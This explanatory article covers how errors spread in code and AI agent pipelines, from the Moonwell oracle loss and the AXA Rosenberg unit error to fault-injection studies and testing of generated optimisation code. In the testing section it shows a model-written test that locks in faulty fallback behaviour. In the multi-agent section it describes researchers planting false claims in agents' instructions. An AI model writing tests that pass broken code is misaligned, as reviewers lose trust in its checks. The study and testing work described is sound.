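The configuration took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February 2026, as part of what Rekt's *Moonwell* describes as a routine upgrade to the price feeds. Moonwell's token holders had approved the upgrade with 99.1% of the vote. Once the new price was live, loans backed by cbETH appeared to have almost no collateral, and bots began to liquidate them within minutes. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the true price. At the oracle's price it was worth about $1,230, so liquidators had to repay very little debt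 to claim it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that people as well as bots rushed to exploit the price.

Monitoring detected the error quickly, and by Rekt's account Moonwell cut the limits on supplying and borrowing cbETH within four minutes. That prevented new loans at the false price, but it did not stop the liquidation of existing ones. Quick detection was of limited use because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days and which nobody could bypass.

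The liquidations left Moonwell with about $1.78 million of bad debt, loans no longer backed by enough collateral. Separately, about 181 borrowers had net losses of $2.68 million, according to a recovery proposal summarised by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Under the proposal, they would receive about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months from future income.

Three months earlier, an oracle had failed in the opposite direction. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how a token called wrsETH briefly appeared to be worth $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, an attacker used the false value to borrow large amounts of other tokens, leaving Moonwell with the bad debt. Overpricing a losing supplier does the importer no harm because the importer only buys. Traders on a lending market, however, can profit from an error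 in either direction, by borrowing against an overpriced asset or taking an underpriced one from others.

### How much blame belongs to the AI

The faulty change to Moonwell's code listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, alongside one of the project's regular contributors. For that reason, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a public database entry with an AI-generated summary, classifies the event as an AI incident. A security auditor initially blamed Claude but later softened the criticism, saying that even a senior developer could have made the mistake. The auditor still faulted the project for inadequate testing.

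Protos reports a similar argument from Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy. He argued that an automated test of the whole system should catch such an error whoever writes the code, and Moonwell had no test for whether a price was sensible. Even comparing the price with the previous day's would have shown a fall of more than 99.9%. According to Rekt, human reviewers and GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, had both approved the change.

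Observers cited by Protos also pointed out that the contributor had more than 1,000 recorded code changes in the week before. This is consistent with the concern that AI produces code faster than people can review it, but it does not show that haste caused this error. Nor does a co-author label show who left out the multiplication. Moonwell's earlier price failures, which Protos traces to market disruption and a hack elsewhere, suggest that its defences against bad prices were weak before this change. The case is good evidence of what a hidden error can do once optimising traders find it, but it gives little support to the claim that AI makes such errors more often than people do.

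### AXA Rosenberg: two years without full risk control

At the investment firm AXA Rosenberg, people wrote the faulty code, and the error stayed hidden for much longer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in an order of February 2011. The firm chose shares with a computer model that had three main parts. One estimated the returns on shares, another estimated their risks, and an optimiser combined these estimates to recommend a portfolio for each client.

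In April 2007, the firm introduced a new version of the risk component. The new version sent some figures as decimals, while other parts of the model used percentages, and the code connecting it to the optimiser failed to convert them. The program kept recommending portfolios, but because of this error the optimiser gave too little weight to common factor risks, such as an industry downturn, which affect many shares at once.

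A unit error of this kind can change which portfolio an optimiser chooses. Suppose the optimiser scores each portfolio as its expected return minus 0.2 times its risk, with both in percentage points. Portfolio X has a return of 8 and a risk of 20, so it scores 4. Portfolio Y has a return of 7 and a risk of 10, so it scores 5 and is chosen. If the risks are supplied as fractions, 0.20 and 0.10, X scores 7.96 and Y scores 6.98. The error shrinks both risks by the same factor, but it raises X's score more because X had the larger deduction for risk. The optimiser now chooses X, which has twice the risk of Y.

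An employee discovered the fault in June 2009, a little over two years after it began. Until then, the financial crisis of 2008 was an obvious alternative explanation for poor results. No one can tell from a portfolio's losses in a crash how much risk its optimiser was supposed to avoid. Moonwell's borrowers, by contrast, could compare the oracle's price with a public market price at any moment.

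After June 2009, some people at the firm knew about the error, but according to the SEC, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and declined to have it fixed immediately. The firm corrected the code that autumn but did not tell clients until April 2010. In the meantime, it attributed the model's poor performance to market volatility. The SEC found that the error had affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

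## When errors compound across steps and agents

AXA Rosenberg's losses came from one fault in the code that joined two components. People often say that errors "compound" as pipelines grow, which can mean three things. A longer pipeline is more likely to contain at least one error. A single error can spread, as when one wrong tariff ends up in the cost table, the plan and a report to the finance department. The damage can also grow until someone corrects the error. The importer can fix a wrong cost in minutes before placing the order, but perhaps not at all once the pumps have shipped.

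These effects can occur separately. A misspelt company name may spread to every document in a firm and do no harm, while a mistaken payment can be ruinous even if it affects only one bank transfer. Most studies measure only one of the three effects, and a large figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

### The compounding argument

The case for expecting more wrong results from longer pipelines has five premises:

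1. Each component sometimes fails silently.
2. The failures are largely separate, so each added component adds a new chance of one.
3. Later components accept the wrong value and build on it.
4. The errors do not cancel each other out.
5. Errors that reach the final result make it worse in a way that matters.

Silent failures in different components are often less independent than assumed in the argument. If every supplier's lookup depends on one tariff server, a fault in that server makes all the lookups fail on the same night. The average number of errors stays the same, but they arrive in fewer, larger batches, which may be easier to notice.

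Errors can also cancel. If ten freight estimates are each off by $1 and are equally likely to be too high or too low, their total will typically be off by about $3, not $10. This happens only when a program adds the numbers together and their errors don't lean in one direction. Tariffs that fall back to 0 are never too high, so their errors don't cancel, and neither do false statements in a written report.

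An error may also reach later steps without changing anything important. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave agents faulty tool results modelled on real production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in only about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the test of task completion. The corrupted values may have been irrelevant to the task, or, as Panthi and Abdelfattah stress, the test may not have checked the part of the result they damaged.

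The most important objection is that later components may catch errors. If they catch enough of them, the length of the pipeline hardly matters.

### Ten components with a 2% failure rate

Suppose a pipeline has ten components, and each fails silently in 2% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that none fails in a given run is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one failure is 18.3%. The average number of failures per run is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

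These figures count the errors that components make, not the errors that survive to the end. Now suppose that each later component catches and removes 70% of the errors that reach it. An error from the tenth component faces no further check, an error from the ninth faces one, and so on:

surviving errors = 0.02 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … + 0.3⁹) ≈ 0.029

The last component accounts for 0.02 of this total. An error from the first component has to get past nine checks, which happens in only about 2 of every 100,000 cases. Adding components at the start of the pipeline therefore barely changes the total, and a final check on the last component's output would reduce it more than another check in the middle.

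This result depends on the checks missing different errors. Suppose instead that no component can detect a particular fifth of the errors, and that each still catches 70% of the rest. The undetectable errors all survive and contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The others contribute 0.8 × 0.029, or about 0.023, so the total is about 0.063.

| Assumption | Surviving errors, 10 components | Surviving errors, 100 components |
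|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.2 | 2 |
| Each later component catches 70% of errors | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| The same, but a fifth of errors are undetectable | 0.063 | 0.42 |

The shared blind spot matters more than the lower average catch rate. If each component caught 87.5% of the detectable errors, it would again catch 70% of all errors, but about 0.058 would still survive. The total would also grow with each added component, as expected from the compounding argument.

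Several checks can easily miss the same error. A tariff of 0 looks like an ordinary value in every component that reads it, and reviewers that run on the same model may overlook the same things. The 2% and 70% figures are illustrative, but researchers have measured how often agents accept a wrong value.

### How often agents accept a wrong tool result

The usual method is fault injection, in which researchers put a fault into a working system and record how it responds. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study silent errors this way. They gave language models faulty tools, including a broken calculator, and found that the models often accepted wrong answers that came without an error message. A short warning in the prompt that the tool might be wrong improved detection. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but later tests show a similar weakness.

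*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that an agent can complete by more than one route. If a tool breaks, the agent can retry it or switch to another. Explicit faults produce an error, while silent faults produce a plausible but wrong result, and both kinds can be temporary or lasting. Recovery rates were about 37% lower after silent faults than after explicit ones, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents trusting corrupted outputs too much.

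*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested seven open models on 180 tasks. Their instructions included a checklist for inspecting tool results. The models completed 55.5% of tasks when there were no faults, 38.3% when errors were explicit, and 23.2% when faults were silent. Explicit errors lowered the completion rate by about 17 percentage points, and silent faults by about 32.

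In a harder test from the same paper, agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, for example that a tissue sample came from a tumour and had passed quality control. In the faulty runs, the server might ignore the last condition or never report more than five records, but it always returned a success status code. With no safeguard, the seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs. The rates for three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranged from 59.0% to 89.4%.

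These rates are high partly because of how the test was designed. The server returned only a number, so the agents couldn't inspect the records, and repeating the query produced the same wrong count. They could have discovered the fault only by sending different queries and comparing the answers. The test is therefore a fair model of the tariff lookup, which also returns only a number, 0, but not of tools whose results contain clues to an error.

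The researchers also tested the models on nine real scientific databases, with documentation that slightly misnamed one search filter. The databases ignored the unknown filter and counted too many records. The open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 57.8%. With correct documentation, the open models were right 92.1% of the time, so the tasks were not too difficult for them.

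If the acceptance rate is 74.0%, each component catches only 26% of errors. Using 26% instead of the 70% catch rate in the ten-component example raises the number of surviving errors from 0.029 to about 0.073. The true number could be closer to 0.2, because a value that gives the first component no sign of an error usually gives the next one none either. Open models often reported a count even after a warning that it had failed a check, so detection alone may not lower the number of surviving errors much.

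Test results vary with the type of fault. Yang and colleagues found a similar figure, 68%, for false search results, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), another fault-injection study, warns against comparing such numbers directly because the tasks, faults and definitions of failure differ. It does find agreement that silent faults are the hardest for agents to handle. It also describes PALADIN, a system that trained agents on examples of failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Those examples were execution errors, so the result doesn't show that training would work as well for plausible wrong values.

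These experiments also leave out some errors. *RITE* (2026), a test for online shopping agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect intermediate value and excludes faults in the agent's own reasoning or memory. A full count of a pipeline's errors would have to include those faults too.

Accepting a wrong tool result can be worse than having no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received misleading tool results with matched agents that received no evidence about the task. Reliable results helped, but persistently misled agents could do worse than agents that received no evidence. In the importer's case, an agent with no tariff tool might at least tell the buyer that duty is not included.

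### A model of how one claim spreads

A tool result reaches one agent at a time, but agents that work together also read each other's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of contagion to describe how a false claim spreads among them. An agent "adopts" the claim if it states the claim as true or relies on it in its work. The model follows *sᵢ(t)*, the probability that agent *i* holds the claim at round *t*:

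*sᵢ(t+1)* = (1 − *δ*) × *sᵢ(t)* + (1 − *sᵢ(t)*) × [1 − ∏(1 − *β* × *sⱼ(t)*)]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The adoption rate, *β*, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading one message by an agent that holds it. The recovery rate, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round, for example after checking it. The first half of the formula covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second half covers new adoptions. If *β* is 0.5 and an agent reads one message from each of two agents that hold the claim, its chance of adopting it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

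While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies, and the claim spreads if

*β* × *ρ(A)* > *δ*

Here *A* is a table of which agents read which others' messages, and *ρ(A)*, its spectral radius, measures how strongly messages circulate among them. In a group of five agents that all read each other's messages, *ρ(A)* is 4. With an adoption rate of 0.1, a false claim spreads in this group unless the recovery rate is above 0.4. If four of the agents instead exchange messages only with the fifth, a central coordinator, *ρ(A)* is 2, and the claim dies out if the recovery rate is above 0.2. Designers can therefore slow an error by making agents less likely to adopt false claims, helping them correct mistakes, or reducing the number of connections.

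The threshold does not work for a one-way chain, such as a planner that passes a document to an engineer, who passes it to a reviewer. No message returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ(A)* is 0 and the formula predicts no growth at any adoption rate. An error can still travel down the whole chain once. In a test with a five-agent chain, the tracked text reached 92% of agents on average. Many data pipelines are one-way, so a favourable result on this threshold does not show that errors won't spread through them.

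The model fitted the observed curves well, but the fit is weak evidence of how agents handle mistakes. Xie and colleagues used groups of five agents over five rounds and counted an agent as affected when its output contained a random codeword. The best-fitting recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025, but a codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis rather than a calibrated prediction.

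### Six agent frameworks and one outdated notice

The main experiment on accidental errors used a false claim with a meaning. Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and tracked how many agents relied on it. They tested six frameworks, which differ in how agents communicate:

- In LangChain and MetaGPT, agents work in sequence, so the claim advanced one agent at a time.
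- In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent directs the others, and the claim spread to the whole team soon after the central agent adopted it.
- In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation, and the claim reached everyone within three steps.

By the end, every agent in five of the frameworks had adopted the claim, as had 89.2% of those in LangChain. The teams included agents assigned to review the others' work, but they did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

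This apparently strong evidence for the compounding argument depends on where the researchers put the notice. They wrote it into the first agent's system instructions, which developers use to tell an agent what to do and which models learn to treat as authoritative. In a separate test, they put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, and it reached the final output close to 0% of the time in almost every combination of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on maths problems, where the claim reached the final output 46.7% of the time.

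The two tests also measured different outcomes, since an agent can adopt a claim that never reaches the final output. Still, the contrast suggests that spread depends heavily on how authoritative the source appears. A silent tool failure probably falls between the two sources. A result from a registered tool isn't an instruction, but agents have more reason to believe it than another agent's unsupported claim.

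Where the error started also mattered. In the two frameworks with a central agent, Xie and colleagues compared a claim that started with that agent (the hub) with one that started with a worker (a leaf).

| Framework | Spread from the hub | Spread from a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |

A worker's claim could spread only if the hub adopted it, so the hub acted as a filter. But if the hub received the wrong claim first, it passed the claim to all the other agents. For the importer, checking what a coordinating agent reads would be more useful than spreading the same effort evenly across all the agents.

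Xie and colleagues also studied late corrections by counting the rounds of work that relied on the false claim before a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction. But the count would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately, because more work would already rely on the claim. The averages support the more modest conclusion that a late correction leaves more work to redo.

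### Tracking claims between agents

The paper proposes a defence that checks each message before another agent receives it. A program splits the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence.

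Many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted, and how they are handled depends on the setting. The fastest setting labels them unverified and passes them on. A balanced setting checks them against outside evidence only if they come from influential agents, such as a hub, and a strict setting checks them all. A tariff of 0 would probably be one of these uncertain claims, so under the fastest setting the next agent would still receive it, labeled unverified.

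On average, the defence kept the false claim out of the final output in at least 89% of runs. That average includes deliberate attacks, while the runs with a plainly worded false claim more closely resemble accidental errors. In MetaGPT, such a claim reached the final output in about 21% of runs without the defence and 0% to 4% with it, depending on the setting. In LangGraph, it did so in about 7% of runs without the defence and 4% to 8% with it, which is no clear improvement. The runs with and without the defence were separate, so small differences mean little.

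Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them worked less well. The false claim still reached the final output in 17.5% of MetaGPT runs and 26.7% of LangGraph runs. But self-review used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. In MetaGPT, it used about 10,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 17,000 for the fastest setting of the defence and 53,000 for the strictest.

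### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. Readers could easily take this to mean that a team of agents makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent, and the paper's description of individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output" encourages that reading.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on records of the agents' activity, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It can't be a ratio of task failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks in the study, and even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate less than 1.9 times as high. For the share of tasks failed, the paper gives ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3.

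The study's comparison is otherwise careful. It covered 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The six task sets included financial analysis, web research and programming. Teams and single agents received the same total token budget. The task error ratios in the table below are calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Task errors relative to one agent | Extra-work measure |
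|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Workers under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, only independent agents did clearly worse than a single agent. They never read each other's messages, and a program joined their outputs, so errors spreading between agents cannot explain their poor result. They repeated each other's work and could not correct it.

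The extra-work measure also had no significant effect in Kim and colleagues' statistical model of performance after they accounted for other features of the team. Differences in efficiency and in the resources used for communication explained the results better.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, agents working under a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because they could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Businesses therefore can't assume that errors compound at the same rate in all their pipelines.

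### Chains that remove errors

Kim and colleagues also found that when agents checked each other's work, through a coordinator or by debate, factual errors were 22.7% lower on average than with a single agent. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, for financial analysis, where agents could compare figures. When agents worked independently, factual errors rose by 4.6%.

Checking did not help equally with every kind of error. Calculations that were off by more than 5% because of accumulated rounding or unit conversion mistakes affected 20.9% to 24.1% of single-agent work. The rate fell to 18.3% with a coordinator or peer debate, but rose to 26.4% when the team had both. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to rounding errors that passed between agents. More communication gave agents more chances both to correct numbers and to copy wrong ones.

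*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about chains of agents. The researchers asked models to write about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and had one or two further models revise the text. A scoring system rated each version from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first version to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one version to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse.

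The improvement came with a drop in factual accuracy, which the study scored separately, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" another 3.8%, removing or distorting statements that had been right. An agent that deletes every doubtful sentence will produce fewer false claims, but it may also remove useful information.

The fall in unsupported claims also partly reflects which model wrote last. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always wrote third. Llama 3 might simply make fewer unsupported claims. A further test gives a fairer comparison because it varied the order. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last. Two earlier drafts therefore seemed to help the same model, but the gain was only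 a little over half the headline result.

Both studies depend on later agents being able to recognise a mistake. A model can check a false statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it can't check last night's tariff on garden pumps that way, because the tariff might have changed since its training ended. Having more agents revise the work should therefore help more with general knowledge than with values that only one tool can supply.

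### Whether stronger models correct errors or entrench them

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that better models catch fewer of each other's mistakes. In their experiment, four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, considered made-up credit applications in sequence. Agents using small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that larger models write more persuasive explanations, which later agents treat as evidence.

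That difference is striking, but the experiment used older open models, and all four agents in each run were copies of a single model. Copies with the same information should often agree, whether they are right or wrong. Other results in the paper favour larger models. The order in which the agents spoke affected approval rates less for large models than for small ones. When the agents instead voted separately and another agent made the final decision, a system of small models approved about 98% of applications, almost regardless of risk. The larger Llama model still approved fewer of the riskier applicants.

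*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found that more capable Qwen2.5 models deferred more to a graph neural network, a tool that classifies items partly from their links to other items. Among the models large enough to use the tool at all, agreement with it rose from 60% to 98% as capability increased. Deference is sensible when the tool has better information than the model, but the strongest model still followed the neural network in a group of cases where the network was right 71% of the time and a simpler tool was right 81% of the time. That model had only 7 billion parameters, so it was far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

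ToolMaze found that larger models recovered from faults better than smaller ones, but this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than general performance on the tasks did. If this pattern holds, stronger models will make fewer mistakes of their own, and a growing share of the remaining failures will come from their tools.

The most useful evidence on this dispute comes from the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*. The table gives the share of runs in which each model reported a wrong count. The last column covers the real databases with slightly wrong documentation.

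| Model | Correct without faults | Wrong, silent fault | Wrong, silent fault with a warning | Wrong, real databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% | 11.3% | 48.9% |
| Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% | 53.9% | 48.9% |
| Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 75.6% |

Sol was the best at the ordinary task but accepted the most wrong counts when nothing indicated a fault. This may be partly because a model that reliably sends the right query and reports the reply will also report a wrong reply. When the harness warned that a count had failed a check, Sol was by far the most careful of the three. It also tied for the fewest errors on the real databases, where agents could see some of the records and try other filters.

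These results fit both sides of the dispute. A stronger model may be better at acting on evidence of an error, but no better at suspecting one when the evidence is missing. Three models from one company can't establish this as a general rule, and newer models may behave differently. If the pattern holds, a stronger purchasing agent would help the importer little unless it could also check tariffs against a source other than the function that returned 0.

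## Testing generated code before anything depends on it

An agent that receives a tariff of 0 usually has nothing to check it against. A developer who tests `tariff_rate` before release can do more, such as disconnecting the tariff server to see what the function returns. But most tests compare a result with the right answer, which often nobody knows. The importer, for example, uses an optimiser because nobody knows the cheapest order in advance. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of correct results.

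AI tools can write tests as well as code, but tests from the same model may rest on the same assumptions. For the tariff function, a model might write:

```python
def test_unknown_product():
    assert tariff_rate("no-such-code", "France") == 0
```

The function passes a test that requires its faulty behavior. If a developer later deletes the handler, the test will fail, and the developer may put the handler back.

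Models also make mistakes when they predict a test's expected result without running any code. In *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* (2024), a model predicted what an existing program would return for each test input, and about 16% of the predictions were wrong. Running the existing program avoids these errors, but this only helps a company that is replacing a program it trusts. For new code, testers have to rely on checks that don't require the full correct answer, such as how the code behaves when something breaks.

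### Static rules and forced failures

A static rule searches code for a suspicious pattern without running the code. Parris's AIRA scanner works this way. A rule might flag every handler that catches all exceptions and doesn't re-raise them. It would check every line, including those that no test runs, and would find the handler in `tariff_rate` in seconds. But it would also flag harmless handlers, so a person has to review what it flags, and it would miss fallbacks that don't use a handler, such as `table.get(product_code, 0)`.

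Fault injection makes the failure happen. The following test replaces the function that loads the table with one that always fails, then requires the error to reach the caller:

```python
def test_table_unavailable(monkeypatch):
    def broken(country):
        raise ConnectionError("tariff server down")
    monkeypatch.setattr(tariffs, "load_tariff_table", broken)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
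        tariffs.tariff_rate("pump", "France")
```

`tariff_rate` returns 0 instead of raising the error, so it fails the test. The tester doesn't need to know any tariff, only that a missing table must not produce a number. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the failures somebody thought to inject. This test, for example, would not reveal what happens when the server sends half a table or last year's table.

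### Rules that outputs must obey

In property-based testing, the tester states an invariant, a rule that must hold whenever the component works correctly, and a program checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. The rule "the rate is never negative" would miss the fallback value of 0. A better rule is that the function either returns the table's entry for a product or raises an exception. Most randomly generated product codes are not in the table, so testing this rule would expose the fallback almost immediately. The tester would still have to simulate a server outage, because random product codes don't cause one.

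Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the results of the two runs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either run. This kind of test can catch the unit error that cut the duty on a $100 pump from $5 to 5 cents. If the tester raises the tariff in the table from 0.05 to 0.10, the landed cost should rise by $5, but it rises by only 5 cents. Checking only that the cost goes up, or that the duty doubles, would miss the error.

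Tests can be too weak to catch errors. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults in the code and calculating the share that the tests detect, called the mutation score. If a developer changes `return 0` to `return 1` in the tariff function and every test still passes, no test checks what happens after a failed lookup.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used this method to check their tests for 224 programming-contest problems. They took the expected results from solutions written by people and had AI agents generate the inputs. On average, the tests ran 96.7% of the lines in sample solutions and detected 86.1% of planted faults. Tests can therefore run a line without detecting a fault in it, although some of the undetected changes had no effect on the output. Tests can also score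 highly when the code is missing a requirement. If the code doesn't restrict users to a permitted folder and no test checks for that restriction, the method has no line to alter.

### ReLoop's threshold test

For optimisation models, testers can derive many relations from mathematics instead of guessing them. ReLoop, the system from the retail-planning study, uses one such relation to look for missing parts. If a limit matters, tightening it drastically should change the cost of the best plan.

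Lian and colleagues first have a language model list the constraints and costs that the problem description calls for. ReLoop then changes the number behind each one, for example by cutting a capacity to a thousandth or multiplying demand by 100, and solves the problem again. It measures

change = |new cost − old cost| / |old cost|

If the change is under 5%, ReLoop warns that the part is probably missing and prompts the language model to repair the code. It logs a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain, and passes the code if the change is larger or the problem becomes unsolvable.

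Suppose the importer needs 1,000 hose connectors, and suppliers A and B can each provide up to 5,000, at $10 and $11 apiece. The best plan buys everything from A for $10,000. Cutting A's limit to 5 units forces the solver to buy 995 from B, which raises the cost to $10,995. ReLoop logs this increase of just under 10% as uncertain. Cutting B's limit doesn't change the cost because the plan buys nothing from B. The cost would also stay the same if B's limit were missing, so ReLoop warns that it is missing even though the model contains it.

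The test still corrected some models. On MAMO-ComplexLP, the set of shorter problems, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, repairing 11 models and breaking 2 correct ones. On the retail problems, strict accuracy did not change. Most of the faulty models there consistently described the wrong problem, and such models react to changed numbers much as a correct one would. Lian and colleagues also list wrong coefficients among the errors the test can't detect. ReLoop undoes any repair that shifts the total cost by more than 4%. This protects correct models from bad repairs but could discard a good repair, since restoring a missing constraint can legitimately make the plan much more expensive.

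### Tests that never flag a correct model

Li and Hai proved that no threshold fixes the problem of false alarms, because the test flags some correct models at any threshold above zero and flags nothing at zero. They replaced the test with a set of sound tests, which never flag a correct result but may miss wrong ones. Each relies on the role a number plays in the problem description, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost.

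One test checks whether the lowest cost moves in the right direction when A's capacity rises. Every plan that was possible before is still possible, so the lowest cost cannot go up. If it does, the model is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct cost to see this. The test allows the cost to stay the same, so B's spare capacity doesn't cause a false alarm.

Another test swaps two options that play identical roles. Suppose supplier A charges $10 per connector and can supply 600, while supplier B charges $11 and can supply 700. The cheapest way to buy 1,000 costs $10,400. If the tester swaps the suppliers' prices and capacities, only the names have changed, so the cost must still be $10,400. Suppose the code wrongly divides whatever price is entered for A by ten. Raising that price still raises the total, so the code passes the direction test. But the total is $5,000 before the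 swap and $3,770 after it, which proves an error.

To measure what the battery detects, Li and Hai started with 326 correct models based on human annotations and planted one error at a time, producing 6,947 faulty versions. They ran the battery both with and without a trusted list of the constraints each model should contain. The table compares the battery with their own version of ReLoop's threshold test, without the repair stage.

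| Planted error | Battery, with list | Battery, no list | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Cost or revenue term omitted | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimises instead of maximises, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
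| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

With the list, the battery detected 56.1% of the errors in the first five rows, which Li and Hai treat as the core types. The threshold test caught a larger share of most error types, but it also flagged more than half of the correct models. Such false alarms can lower accuracy. When Li and Hai used each method to filter eight candidate models per problem on a set of easy problems, accuracy fell from 43.6% with simple majority voting to 29.8% with the threshold test. With the battery it was 42.4%, not significantly different from majority voting.

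### What the battery cannot see

The zeros for a doubled objective and a redundant constraint follow from the mathematics. Doubling every cost leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so the solver chooses the same plan. Li and Hai therefore consider the error harmless, but it also doubles the stated total. If a finance program reads that total, it will budget twice the right amount.

The tests miss a constraint that the code wrongly adds if it never affects the best plan in any test case. Code that caps all orders at 50,000 units, for example, would pass if no test order came near that size. A number that is wrong by a constant factor, because of a unit error, for example, passes almost every test except the swap. The swap requires two options with identical roles, and many problems have no such pair.

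The most serious limitation for generated code is that the battery detects 0.0% of omitted constraints when there is no trusted list of constraints. Its main test for omissions sets a limit to zero and checks that the problem becomes unsolvable, but somebody has to establish that it should. If the only list comes from the generated model, it will lack the omitted constraint too. In practice, businesses ask AI to write these models because they don't already have one, and dropped constraints are among the most common errors.

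The promise of no false alarms also holds only if each number is assigned the right role. In a more realistic trial, a small language model read the roles from the problem text. The battery then flagged 155 of 562 generated models that had given the expected answer. Li and Hai traced 76.8% of these flags to misread roles, and the other flagged models had real defects. An extra consistency check cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong models detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

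*VeriSimpl* (2026) checks for missing requirements by using the solver to turn a generated model into simpler questions, which a language model answers from the problem description. For the importer, one question might be whether an order for 6,000 units from supplier A is allowed. The answer could reveal an omitted limit without a trusted list, but only if the language model reads the description correctly.

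### Testing a component inside the system it will join

Some errors appear only when a component interacts with others. In one example from *OptiLoop*, a seller has to respond to a retailer's proposed orders. Each of the seller's warehouses receives 25 units of every product per week, and the problem description also gives a cost for making each unit. The language model treated these as two separate supplies, a fixed free delivery and optional paid production, so the solver set production to zero and shipped the free goods.

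A check of the generated code found nothing clearly wrong because the program ran, returned a feasible plan and included a production cost in its objective. *OptiLoop* then connected the program to a trusted retailer program and compared how it responded to requests for 30 and 80 units. Shipping more should have cost the seller more, but the program's results showed the seller better off. After a repair based on this evidence, the program's costs matched the reference, whereas with static checks alone they were off by 89.9%.

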